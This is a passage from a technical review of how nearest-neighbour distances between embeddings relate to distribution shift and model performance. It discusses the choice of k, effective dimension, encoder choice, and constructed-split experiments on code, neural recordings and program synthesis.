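At $k=1$, a low score means that the training set contains at least one similar example. At $k=100$, it means that the training set contains many. Consider three new examples. The first lies 0.2 from a single stray training example and 2 from all the others. The second belongs to a rare type, and lies 0.5 from the five training examples of that type and 2 from the rest. The third belongs to a common type and lies 0.5 from several hundred training examples. Their average distances are:

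| New example | k=1 | k=5 | k=100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a stray training example | 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.98 |
| Rare type, five training examples | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.93 |
| Common type, hundreds of training examples | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At $k=1$, the example beside the stray looks the most familiar of the three. At $k=100$, the rare-type example looks almost as unfamiliar as the one beside the stray, because 95 of its 100 neighbours belong to other types. The middle value of $k$ works well here only because it happens to equal the size of the small cluster, and that size is rarely known in advance.

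*Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) reports the stray-example problem in a detector of AI-generated images. A few outliers in the reference set were close to some generated images, so those images received small distances. Accuracy was poor at $k=1$ and nearly constant from $k=10$ to $k=50$.

Mislabelled training examples cause a related problem at $k=1$. The distance ignores labels, so a new example very close to a mislabelled one gets a low score, even though the model may have learned the wrong answer there. With a larger $k$, the score stays low only if other training examples are also nearby, and most of those will usually have correct labels.

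A larger $k$ gives less protection against duplicates. Vashist and colleagues built a set from 10,000 distinct ImageNet photographs, including each one five times, and measured the distance from other real photographs to this set. At $k=3$ the distance was 10.53, compared with about 11.2 for 10,000 photographs without copies. The three nearest neighbours in the duplicated set are copies of the same photograph, so $k=3$ gives the distance that $k=1$ would give without the copies, which was 10.57 in a separate test.

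### The average distance and the k-th distance

"k-nearest-neighbour distance" can mean two different scores. One is the average over the $k$ nearest training examples, as in the general formula. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022), which describes a way to find unfamiliar regions within an image, uses this average with Euclidean distance. The other score is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour alone:

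$$r_k(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert_2,$$

where $z(x)$ is the embedding of the new example and $z_{(k)}$ that of its $k$-th nearest training example. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used this second score to detect unusual images. They rescaled every embedding to length 1 and set a threshold on the distance that accepts, typically, 95% of in-distribution images.

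The $k$-th distance does not include the distances to closer neighbours, as the average does. For the example beside the stray, the $k$-th distance is 2 at $k=2$, while the average is only 1.1. A value of $k$ that works well for one score may therefore work less well for the other.

Sun and colleagues chose $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000, settling on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Each dataset has 50,000 small training images, split into 10 classes in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so 200 neighbours can cover two-fifths of it. Much smaller values did best in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), which uses the $k$-th distance as a baseline for finding biased human ratings of chatbot answers. Of seven values from 1 to 100, the best was 5 for ratings that favoured long answers and 10 for ratings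 that favoured flattery.

All of these are detection results. The unusual images in the CIFAR-10 tests included house numbers, textures and scenes. Images in this kind of test typically belong to none of the classifier's classes, so no prediction can be correct and a performance drop is undefined.

### How distance depends on k and on the number of training examples

A simple approximation shows how the distance should change with $k$. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $p$ their density around a new example, and $d$ the number of dimensions the embeddings effectively occupy. A ball of radius $r$ around the new example contains about $n\,p\,V_d\,r^d$ training examples, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The $k$-th neighbour lies where this count reaches $k$, so

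$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,p\,V_d}\right)^{1/d} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

As $k$ rises from 1 to 100, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour grows 10-fold at $d=2$ but only 1.58-fold at $d=10$. The effect of density also weakens as $d$ grows. A tenfold drop in density multiplies distances by 3.16 at $d=2$ but by only 1.26 at $d=10$. In high dimensions, a distance slightly above the in-distribution baseline can therefore correspond to a large fall in density.

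For large $k$, the average of the first $k$ distances is about $d/(d+1)$ of the $k$-th distance, or 91% at $d=10$. The two scores therefore rank new examples almost identically when the density around each one is even.

The sweep by Vashist and colleagues fits this approximation well. They measured the average distance from 10,000 generated images to 10,000 real ImageNet photographs, using Inception-v3 embeddings. The right-hand column of the table starts from their value at $k=1$ and applies the formula with $d=10$, the whole number that best matches their value at $k=100$.

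| k | Measured distance | Formula with d=10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.50 | 10.50 |
| 3 | 11.04 | 11.16 |
| 5 | 11.47 | 11.57 |
| 10 | 12.32 | 12.24 |
| 20 | 13.37 | 13.01 |
| 50 | 14.53 | 14.18 |
| 100 | 15.12 | 15.17 |

Inception-v3 embeddings have 2,048 coordinates, but their nearest-neighbour distances grow with $k$ as if they had about ten dimensions. Vashist and colleagues present this smooth rise as an advantage over older measures, some of which reach their maximum as $k$ grows and then can't distinguish anything. The sweep tests only the measure's stability, since it doesn't involve a classifier or measure accuracy.

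The same formula predicts that distances shrink as the training set grows, because more examples leave smaller gaps between them. In the set-size test by Vashist and colleagues, the distance at $k=1$ fell from 10.57 with 10,000 photographs to search to 9.90 with 30,000 and 9.56 with 50,000. This fall matches $d \approx 16$. With $d=10$, the distance at 50,000 would have been about 9.0.

The two estimates of $d$ probably differ because photographs form clusters. A random set of 10,000 ImageNet photographs contains about ten from each of the 1,000 classes. Beyond $k=10$, many neighbours must come from other classes, so distances rise faster than they would in one evenly filled region. The effective dimension therefore depends on the scale of measurement. Yu and colleagues found a similar dependence when they estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 embeddings from nearest neighbours. Their estimates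 tracked generalisation error on the same distribution more closely as they raised the number of neighbours from 100 to 500.

### Matching set sizes

Set size has a large effect on the distance compared with the differences researchers may care about. With 10,000 real photographs as the searched set, the distance at $k=1$ was 10.50 for the generated images and 10.59 for other real photographs. Enlarging the searched set fivefold changed the distance by about 1, roughly ten times that gap.

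Distances are therefore comparable only if the searched sets contain the same number of examples. A held-out baseline meets this condition automatically when the held-out data and the new data search the same training set. But the condition is easy to violate in other ways:

- A team that keeps adding training data will see the distance fall even if the new data stay the same. At $d=16$, doubling the training set lowers it by about 4%. The team has to recompute the baseline whenever the training set changes.
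- A baseline that measures one half of the training set against the other searches only half as many examples. It comes out too high and can hide a slight shift.
- A model trained on a million examples will tend to have smaller distances than a model trained on ten thousand, even if the new data are equally unusual for both.

The simplest remedy is to draw a random sample from the larger set, so that both searches cover the same number of examples, and to repeat this a few times. The formula also suggests keeping $k/n$ constant, though this adjustment is only approximate. In the test with 50,000 photographs, increasing $k$ from 1 to 3 raised the distance from 9.56 to 10.09, about halfway back to its value with 10,000.

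Changing the distance function doesn't remove the effect. Vashist and colleagues repeated the test with cosine distance and four others, including Manhattan and Euclidean, and enlarging the training set fivefold lowered each distance by 9% to 10%. The embedding made more difference, with the drop growing from 10.9% for the smallest of four DINOv2 models to 14.4% for the largest. By the formula, these drops correspond to effective dimensions of about 14 and 10, although the largest model's embeddings have four times as many coordinates as the smallest's.

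### Which neighbourhood size separates shifted code

If training examples were spread evenly, a large $k$ would be better for detecting shift. For example, if $d=10$, an in-distribution example might have its nearest neighbour at distance 1 and its hundredth at 1.58. A shifted example 1 unit off the region containing the data would have these neighbours at $\sqrt{1+1}\approx1.41$ and $\sqrt{1+1.58^2}\approx1.87$. The gap between the two examples shrinks from 0.41 to 0.29, but chance variation shrinks much faster, because the $k$-th distance varies by a fraction of roughly $1/(d\sqrt{k})$, which is 10% at $k=1$ and 1% at $k=100$.

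Ievtushenko and colleagues found the opposite in their study of security flaws in C and C++ code. Their data consist of 8,065 pairs, each made up of a function with a flaw and the same function after a programmer fixed it. They kept both members of a pair in the same group and removed duplicates, so that no test function also appeared in training. The 845 test pairs fall into five groups:

| Group | Share of test pairs | Relation to the training data |
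|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.2% | ordinary held-out pairs |
| Seen pattern | 18.9% | kind of flaw and kind of fix both occur in training |
| New pattern | 21.1% | kind of flaw occurs in training, kind of fix does not |
| New project | 17.5% | whole software project absent from training |
| Later period | 14.3% | flaws disclosed in 2024 |

The first two groups are in-distribution and the other three are shifted. The researchers grouped the changed lines by text similarity, separately for each kind of flaw, to find kinds of fix. They assigned pairs by project first, then by date, then by pattern, so each pair belongs to only one group.

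They then computed the AUROC of the distance for each kind of shift. The "mean" column gives the average over the three shifts for the best setting at each $k$.

| k | New project | New pattern | Later period | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.720 | 0.794 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.693 | 0.740 | 0.721 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.673 | 0.735 | 0.703 |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.659 | 0.709 | 0.676 |
| 20 | 0.721 | 0.623 | 0.676 | 0.650 |
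| 30 | 0.713 | 0.609 | 0.651 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.706 | 0.597 | 0.622 | 0.611 |
| 100 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.589 | 0.598 |

The mean falls at every step. Ievtushenko and colleagues attribute this to the structure of code, where a function is familiar if it matches even one recurring way of writing something, and these patterns form small clusters. A function in one of these clusters resembles the rare type in the earlier example, which looks unfamiliar at $k=100$. The exception is functions from new projects, which are separated best at $k=3$. The researchers suggest that a project's conventions form small cohesive neighbourhoods. The paired design may also contribute. Each training function has a nearly identical partner, so the second neighbour may often be the first one's partner and add little information.

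Each value in the three group columns is the best result for that group and $k$ over all layers and treatments of the embedding, so the winning setting can differ between groups. At $k=1$, the three values average 0.753, whereas the best single setting achieved 0.739. A user who has to choose one setting before seeing the shift can't expect to get all three values.

Even 0.739 is probably somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of hundreds of combinations of layer, treatment, model version and $k$, and the study does not report confirming it on a separate set of shifts. With the better of the two treatments, the average over layers and model versions was only 0.613.

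### Layers, whitening and fine-tuning

The embeddings in the code study come from CodeBERT, which has twelve layers. At layer 0, before the model processes any context, the AUROC was exactly 0.500 because Ievtushenko and colleagues took the embedding from a marker token at the start of the input, which has the same vector for every function at that stage. Layer 1 reached 0.711, layer 3 was best at 0.739, and layers 8 to 12 scored between 0.700 and 0.717.

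The choice of layer mattered less than the choice of $k$, as long as the layer was not 0. Separation peaked at a different layer for each shift: layer 3 for new projects, layer 4 for the later period and layer 10 for new patterns.

Whitening is a treatment that puts all directions of the embedding space on the same scale. If one coordinate usually varies by 10 across the training set and another by 0.1, a change of 1 in the second is ten times its normal variation, but it hardly affects the distance. Whitening corrects this with

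$$z_{\text{white}} = (\Lambda+\epsilon I)^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(h-\mu),$$

where $h$ is the original embedding and $\mu$ the average training embedding. The columns of $U$ are the main directions of variation in the training set, $\Lambda$ contains the variance along each, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by numbers near zero. Whitening raised the best mean AUROC from 0.710 to 0.739 and the average over layers and model versions from 0.576 to 0.613.

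Whitening gives full weight to directions that hardly vary in the training data, whether or not the classifier uses them. This helps detect unusual inputs, but when predicting performance it could cause more false alarms from directions that don't affect the loss. The study did not test this. Its accuracy results use only the setting that had best separated the groups (whitened embeddings from layer 3, with $k=1$).

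Ievtushenko and colleagues compared the original CodeBERT with versions fine-tuned, or trained further, to recognise flaws. The original reached 0.739 and the fine-tuned versions at most 0.735. They conclude that fine-tuning loses information about unfamiliar code, but a difference of 0.004 between single training runs is weak evidence for this.

Sun and colleagues found that the training method had a large effect on detecting unusual images. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Contrastive training raised the average AUROC from 0.946 to 0.979. At a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, it reduced the share of unusual images that also passed from 29% to 11%. Ievtushenko and colleagues also used contrastive learning, on code, but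 did not see a similar gain. A plausible reason for the difference is that the unusual images belong to none of the training classes, so they tend to fall in the empty space between compact clusters. Shifted code has the same two classes as the training code, flawed and fixed, so pulling each class together may pull the shifted functions in too.

### Choosing the encoder

O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, show how much it can matter which part of a model the embeddings come from. They studied a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. For each attempt at a task, they averaged the distances from its camera images to the controller's training images, and tested whether failed attempts had larger average distances than successful ones.

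Using the same distance formula, the AUROC averaged 0.82 over two simulated benchmarks and two real-robot tasks with embeddings from the controller's image encoder, but 0.57 with embeddings of the same images after they had passed through the controller's language model. On one simulated benchmark, the language-model embeddings gave an AUROC of 0.31, which means that failed attempts usually lay closer to the training data than successful ones.

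Even with the better embedding, the AUROC was only 0.66 when the robot had to pull the lid off a pen. O'Mahoney and Havoutis attribute this to failures in which the robot grasps the lid correctly and then loses its grip, which the camera hardly shows. A different image encoder would probably not help, since it would receive the same images.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) examined which neighbours an encoder retrieves in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. A router decides which of several language models should answer a prompt. Their router finds the 100 nearest training prompts and picks the model that did best on them after a penalty for cost. They tested it on prompts from benchmarks left out of training, using two embeddings: one from an encoder trained to capture meaning, and one from a language model's internal state just before it answers the prompt.

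| Embedding | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-based encoder | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Meaning-based encoder, neighbours with the same answer format only | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| Inner state of a language model | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| No neighbours, always the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |

The numbers are average scores after the cost penalty, on two collections of benchmarks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, always choosing one model worked as well as or better than using neighbours found with the meaning-based encoder. Those neighbours often matched the new prompt in topic but not in format, for example a multiple-choice question paired with one that needed a free answer. On RouterBench, 76.4% of neighbours found with the meaning-based encoder shared the new prompt's format, compared with 99.9% of those found with the inner state. Torti and colleagues did not relate distances to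 performance drops, but their result bears on the neighbour loss, the other half of the smoothness bound. That loss is informative only if neighbouring inputs are similar in the ways that determine whether a model succeeds.

General rankings of encoders may not identify the right one. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) turned rows of census data into text, embedded them with four highly ranked encoders and trained classifiers to predict income. The encoders' places on a popular leaderboard did not match the classifiers' performance, and many of the classifiers predicted the same class for every person. The study did not measure distances, so it is only a warning against choosing an encoder by its leaderboard rank.

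Changing the encoder can also reverse the ranking of whole datasets by distance. Vashist and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance to real photographs for images from two generators, Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2. Drifting-L's images were closer with Inception-v3 embeddings (1.24, versus 1.48 for iMF-XL/2) but farther away with DINOv2 embeddings (213 versus 139).

*TabMF* (2026) compares encoders against actual performance drops, but uses a different distance. Each encoder represents a whole dataset as one vector, and the distance is between the vectors for the in-distribution and shifted data. Across nine prediction tasks on tables, the Spearman correlation between this distance and the published average drop in accuracy was 0.933 and 0.917 for the paper's two encoders and 0.850 for the best alternative. The first two values differ by the smallest step possible with nine tasks. The paper does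 not conclude which encoder is better.

### Neighbourhood size and performance

None of these sweeps tests $k$ against measured performance drops, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis come closest. They used the distance to train the robot controller, rewarding it for staying close to familiar images. They report that the success rate was insensitive to $k$ and chose $k=10$, but give no figures. Their result also concerns how useful the distance is for training rather than how well it predicts a drop in performance.

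Tuning also made little difference in the routing study. Torti and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour router with a fixed $k=100$ to one whose settings they chose on held-out training benchmarks. The tuned router scored between 0.005 lower and 0.003 higher than the fixed one, whereas changing the encoder raised the fixed router's score by 0.039 and 0.020.

A larger $k$ worked better in one comparison in the code study. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested whether fixed functions that the classifier wrongly flagged lay closer to flawed training functions than to fixed ones. The difference between the two distances ranked these false alarms with an AUROC of 0.591 using one neighbour from each class and 0.635 using ten. Unlike the plain distance, this score uses the training labels, but the result shows that the best $k$ for recognising errors can differ from the best $k$ for recognising shift,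 even in the same dataset.

For whole datasets, small changes in $k$ may hardly matter. Vashist and colleagues measured the distance from images by 32 generators to real photographs, using DINOv2 embeddings scaled to length 1. Changing $k$ from 1 to 3 swapped only one adjacent pair in the ranking of the 32 sets. Leaving the embeddings at their original lengths swapped four adjacent pairs. A Spearman correlation between these distances and any set of performance drops would therefore be almost the same at $k=1$ and $k=3$. The test does not extend to $k=100$, where clusters of different sizes could change the ranking.

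### Choosing settings in practice

This evidence supports starting with a $k$ between 1 and 10 and checking whether the ranking of datasets stays the same across that range. Using $k=1$ is risky if the training set contains many outliers. If the training set consists of many small clusters, as in the code study, a $k$ of 50 or 100 will make familiar but rare examples look shifted. Removing duplicates first ensures that the $k$ neighbours are distinct examples.

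Choosing the embedding deserves more effort than choosing $k$. The best available test is to compare encoders and layers on a few past shifts with known labels, by how closely their distances track the actual drops in accuracy. Choosing settings on some of these shifts and checking them on others avoids the optimistic bias of reporting the best of hundreds of settings. Without labelled shifts, one can use the published sweeps to choose a setting that may detect unfamiliar data, but they give little reason to expect that setting to predict a loss of accuracy.

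## Controlled experiments with constructed train–test splits

Experimenters can create a known kind of distribution shift by splitting a single dataset according to a rule, for example by training a model on the brighter photographs and testing it on the darkest quarter. They can also make the shift larger or smaller. If the rule depends only on the inputs, the split produces a pure covariate shift. A random split of the same data, with the same labels and training procedure, gives the in-distribution baseline. Shifts that occur naturally are harder to interpret. When a hospital replaces its scanner, its patients and the doctors who label the images may change at the same time. If a model then does worse, it's hard to tell which change was responsible, or whether a distance between embeddings captured it.

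A single split gives only one pair of distance and performance values, and its shift may be smaller than it looks. Milbich, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Generalization under Out-Of-Distribution Shifts in Deep Metric Learning*, examined three standard benchmarks for networks that retrieve pictures of the same class. In all three, the test classes are absent from training, but in the benchmark of product photographs the Fréchet distance between the training and test sets was only 3.43, compared with 0.98 for a random split. By swapping whole classes between the two sets and then removing some, Milbich and colleagues built series of splits with distances reaching more than 200. The performance of every method they tested fell steadily as the distance grew. They didn't compute nearest-neighbour distances, but the experiments that did are also based on building many splits with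 graded amounts of shift.

### Predicting how neurons respond to images

Madan and colleagues carried out the most direct test of the one-sided nearest-neighbour distance on constructed splits. They showed 8,233 different photographs to seven macaque monkeys over 109 recording sessions, while electrodes recorded neurons in the part of the brain that recognises objects. Their models predict how strongly each neuron responds to a photograph. A fixed, pretrained image network turns the photograph into an embedding, and a linear model fitted to the training photographs predicts the response from the embedding.

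The performance score for each neuron is the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses across the test photographs, divided by the highest value that the noise in the recordings allows. A score of 1 means that the model predicts the neuron's responses as well as the noise allows. Each session's score is the median over its neurons.

For each session, Madan and colleagues built 15 splits from five attributes calculated from the pixels: hue, saturation, contrast, intensity and colour temperature. For each attribute, they held out the photographs with the highest quarter of values, the lowest quarter, or a band in the middle. This gave 1,635 splits in total. They compared performance on these splits with performance on a random split that held out 25% of the photographs.

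Performance fell in all three kinds of hold-out and for all eight image networks tested. With the highest values held out, the models kept between 20% and 66% of their in-distribution score, depending on the attribute and the network. Holding out the middle band is a useful check because the training set still contains photographs with higher and lower values. A model can do badly on the missing values even though they fall within the range it was trained on.

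They also built splits directly from distance. In each session they picked a random photograph as a seed and sorted the others by cosine distance from it, using embeddings from ResNet18, a small image classifier. The closest 80% supplied the training set and an in-distribution test set. They discarded the next 10% to leave a gap, then used photographs between the 90th and 95th percentiles as a "near" test set and those beyond the 95th as a "far" one.

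Madan and colleagues then compared three measures of shift:

- **Nearest-neighbour distance:** the one-sided cosine distance at $k=1$.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):** a distance computed from average similarities within and between the two sets.
- **A train-versus-test classifier:** a model trained to tell which set a photograph came from. The more accurate it is, the larger the shift.

Nearest-neighbour distance correlated most strongly with OOD performance. The Spearman correlation was −0.49 on the distance-based splits and −0.45 on the attribute-based splits, so larger distances went with worse predictions.

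A plausible reason that nearest-neighbour distance outperformed the classifier is that a classifier's accuracy stays at 100% once it separates two sets perfectly, even if the shift grows larger. MMD averages over all pairs of photographs, so it can be large even when each test photograph has one close match in the training set, which could explain why it also did worse. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

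### Why the distance-based result is partly built in

The near and far test sets were chosen by ResNet18 distance, and the nearest-neighbour distance also uses ResNet features. The choice of photographs therefore largely determines which test set has the larger distance, regardless of the neural data.

The geometry makes this precise. Suppose every training photograph lies within an angle $\theta_1$ of the seed and every test photograph lies at least $\theta_2$ away, with $\theta_2 > \theta_1$. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between a test photograph and any training photograph is at least $\theta_2-\theta_1$. The nearest-neighbour distance then has a guaranteed minimum:

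$$d_1(\text{new}\to\text{train}) \;\ge\; 1-\cos(\theta_2-\theta_1).$$

If the training photographs reach 60 degrees from the seed and the test photographs start at 75, the minimum cosine distance from a test photograph to its nearest training photograph is 1 − cos 15° ≈ 0.03. Actual distances will usually be well above this minimum, because the nearest training photograph rarely lies on the direct line towards the seed. The minimum is higher for the far set than for the near set, and the in-distribution set has none.

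Performance is likely, though not guaranteed, to fall with distance under this construction, because a linear model fitted to one region of an embedding space is poorly constrained in another. The result shows that performance falls along a direction that the embedding represents. A user who faces an unknown shift also needs to know whether the embedding represents that shift.

The attribute-based splits are a better test because Madan and colleagues chose the photographs by pixel statistics rather than by embedding distance. ResNet18's embeddings could have been insensitive to hue, for example, and the distance would then have stayed near its in-distribution value while performance fell. The correlation of −0.45 means that the distance was related to some of the variation in difficulty.

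Building the splits with one embedding and measuring distances with another would also reduce the circularity. Milbich and colleagues repeated their split construction with other networks to check that the splits didn't depend on the original network.

### How much a correlation of −0.45 explains

The square of a Spearman correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. It is 0.24 for the distance-based splits and 0.20 for the attribute-based ones, so roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of the variation in the performance ranking is unexplained.

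If distance and score roughly follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of −0.45 means that, of two randomly chosen splits, the one with the smaller distance will have the better score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Distance is therefore useful for deciding which of many datasets to check first, but it is a poor basis for trusting a model on any one of them.

The pooled correlation also mixes differences between splits with differences between sessions. A session with fewer photographs has a smaller training set, which tends to raise nearest-neighbour distances and probably worsens the linear model's predictions. Pooling such sessions with larger ones would produce a negative correlation even if no split contained a shift. Differences between monkeys or electrodes could instead add noise that hides a stronger relation within each session. Computing the correlation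 separately for the 15 splits of each session, then averaging the results, would remove both effects.

Distance is also correlated with the score itself, not with the drop in performance. A session whose neurons are hard to predict has low scores on every split, including the random one. Subtracting the in-distribution score would show whether distance predicts the drop caused by the shift.

The number of splits overstates the evidence. The 15 splits of one session reuse the same neurons and photographs, and a photograph in one split's test set is often in another's training set. If a session happened to have unusual neurons, they would affect all 15 results. Sessions with the same monkey aren't fully independent either. The table shows approximately how the uncertainty around −0.45 would change with the number of independent observations, based on a standard approximation.

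| What counts as independent | Number | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every split | 1,635 | −0.49 to −0.41 |
| Every session | 109 | −0.59 to −0.29 |
| Every monkey | 7 | −0.90 to +0.46 |

The top row is too optimistic, and the bottom row is too pessimistic because several sessions with one monkey provide more information than one session. Resampling whole sessions or whole monkeys, and recomputing the correlation each time, would give a fair interval.

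*DNN-based encoding models for the visual cortex fail to generalize* (Madan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier short paper from the same group, reports a much stronger correlation (−0.76) on distance-based splits, based on 49 sessions. The paper labels this figure "R²", which can't be negative, but also describes it as a Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits the values themselves. The fuller study uses more sessions and a rank correlation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The −0.76 figure is also subject to the circularity problem.

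The short paper includes a test that the fuller study omits. Models kept 84% of their in-distribution score when whole categories of objects were held out, but only 20% when the highest-intensity photographs were held out. Embedding distance might rank these two shifts in the wrong order. ResNet18 was trained to tell categories apart, so it might place unfamiliar categories far from the training set and bright photographs of familiar objects close to it. This is a conjecture, because the paper gives no distances for the two splits.

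In the version published at NeurIPS in late 2024, Madan and colleagues still claim that cosine distance strongly predicts performance, and they add that the ranking of models changed drastically from one shift to another. A distance computed with one fixed network has the same value for every model, so it can't predict which model will perform best under a given shift.

### A similar test with human brain scans

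Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, trained models to predict the brain activity of eight people viewing photographs of natural scenes. They tested the models on scans of the same people viewing 284 artificial images in eight classes, such as noise patterns, spirals and single words. To measure how far each class was from the training data, they placed all brain responses on a two-dimensional map that roughly preserves the differences between them, then averaged the class's distances to all the training responses, not only the nearest.

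Across the image classes, this distance had a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with prediction accuracy. Gifford and colleagues also used each model's predictions to rank the images a person might have been looking at, and recorded how far down the ranking the correct image came. Distance had a correlation of 0.65 with this position. With the same models and images, the correlation can therefore be moderate or fairly strong, depending on the measure of performance.

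The statistical test treats each of the eight people as one observation, which handles the independence problem better than counting every split. But the distance is calculated from recorded brain responses, which the models have to predict. Researchers can't calculate it until they have recorded responses to the new images, so the result is stronger evidence that distance is linked to difficulty than that it can forecast performance in practice.

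### Programs at a known distance

Large language models are difficult to test in this way because outsiders rarely know what their training data contain. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided this problem by training small transformers from scratch on a miniature programming language. Each program takes one number, $x$, and combines up to six operations, such as addition, multiplication, sine and square root. They listed all valid programs and kept about 7 million. A model receives 1,000 input–output pairs from a hidden program and must write a program that produces the same outputs.

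Voigt and colleagues described every program by two vectors of 32 numbers each. These come from fixed calculations instead of a trained neural network, so they are embeddings only in a loose sense:

- **The semantic vector describes behaviour.** The researchers ran the program on a grid of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve mattered, and compressed the result.
- **The syntactic vector describes form.** They broke the program's tree of operations into small overlapping pieces, counted the pieces and compressed the counts.

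The programs $x+x-x$ and $x$ have the same semantic vector but different syntactic vectors. $\sin(x)+x$ and $\sin(x)\times x$ have similar trees but produce quite different curves.

In one experiment, Voigt and colleagues varied how often different kinds of programs occurred while keeping the range of programs the same. They made a "semantic" and a "syntactic" collection by favouring programs far from their five nearest neighbours in the corresponding space, which spreads the sample more evenly, and a "diverse" collection by sampling evenly over distinct behaviours. Each training set had a million programs and each test set a thousand. The table shows the share of test programs solved in a single attempt.

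| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Voigt and colleagues also measured how far solved and unsolved programs lay from their nearest training program. On the diverse test set, where all distances were small, the two groups' distances were nearly the same. On the shifted test sets, solved programs were on average clearly closer to the training set than unsolved ones, in both spaces. They compare the distributions in a chart but don't report an AUROC, so it's unclear how well the distance would identify individual failures.

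The distance was less informative for comparing whole test sets. Programs in the semantic and syntactic test sets were, on average, farther from their nearest training programs than those in the diverse test set, yet the model trained on diverse programs solved almost the same share of all three. Closer programs can be easier within each test set even if a test set with a larger average distance is no harder overall.

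In another experiment, Voigt and colleagues found the centre of each space and drew a boundary around the 80% of programs closest to it. They trained on programs inside the boundary and tested on other programs either inside or outside it.

| Space used for the boundary | Solved inside | Solved outside | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 13.1% | 13.1% | none |
| Syntactic | 18.8% | 13.0% | −30% |

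Crossing the boundary raised the distance to the nearest training example in both the semantic and syntactic embedding spaces, but only the syntactic shift reduced performance. Semantic distance would therefore have wrongly predicted a drop in performance, a clear example of the theoretical problem that distance can increase along directions that don't affect the loss.

The syntactic distance did track the drop, but a user couldn't compute it. The inputs and outputs given to the model determine the semantic vector, whereas the syntactic vector comes from the correct program, which the model is supposed to find. The syntactic boundary also selects test cases by their answers, so the split isn't a pure covariate shift in the model's inputs.

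Even at a fixed distance, the size of the drop depends on how performance is scored. With ten attempts per problem instead of one, the models solved 41.6% of programs inside the syntactic boundary and 30.5% outside. The relative drop was slightly smaller, at 27%, but the drop in percentage points nearly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.1. A rule for predicting the drop from distance would therefore have to be fitted separately for each scoring method.

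In the main experiments, the share of programs solved was roughly the same at every length, so length is unlikely to explain why distant programs are harder. Another possible explanation is that the training set often contained a different program with the same behaviour as the test program. Voigt and colleagues checked this by keeping only the shortest program for each behaviour and training on 100,000 of them.

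The task became much harder, and the best single-attempt result fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. In the shifted test sets, solved programs were still closer to the training set on average than unsolved ones. Crossing the syntactic boundary now reduced performance by 56%, but only from 0.4% to 0.2%. Longer programs also failed more often in this version, so the rerun doesn't rule out length as an explanation.

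### Distance and errors without a constructed shift

The program study found no link between distance and success when there was no shift, but an earlier study of image classifiers, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022), found one. The paper responds to an argument that neural networks almost always extrapolate. That argument defined interpolation as predicting inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. With hundreds of dimensions, almost every new example falls outside this region.

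Bonnasse-Gahot trained three multilayer perceptrons and three convolutional networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. He took 128-dimensional embeddings from the last layer before classification and compressed them with another network. In 16 dimensions, about half of the test images fell inside the convex hull, so he could compare the effect of being inside the hull with the effect of distance.

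Images closer to the training set were more likely to be classified correctly whether or not they were inside the hull, while hull membership did not reliably predict correct classification across the different networks. In the original embeddings, the distances of correctly and incorrectly classified images also differed more for better networks. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the study examined which predictions fail and did not measure how far performance falls under a shift.

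He tried three distances: Euclidean and cosine distance to the nearest training image, and Euclidean distance to the nearest training image of the correct class. Requiring the neighbour to share the correct class did not change the overall pattern. The exception was the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which classified poorly and gave different results for some of the distances.

The correct-class distance can be large even when the plain distance is small. For example, a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9 might be at distance 0.1 from its nearest training image, a 9, and at distance 3 from the nearest 4. The plain distance then suggests that the image resembles the training data, while the correct-class distance suggests an error. In the last layer of a trained classifier, each class tends to form its own cluster, so being far from the correct class is nearly the same as being misclassified.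 Computing the correct-class distance also requires the new image's label, so it is useful for studying errors but not for predicting them.

The choice of embedding may explain why Bonnasse-Gahot found a link within the training distribution and Voigt and colleagues did not. A classifier's last layer tends to place ambiguous images between clusters, where there are few training images, so the distance partly reflects the classifier's uncertainty. The vectors in the program study are independent of the model, so a program that is hard for the model can still be close to many training programs.

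### From one change to several

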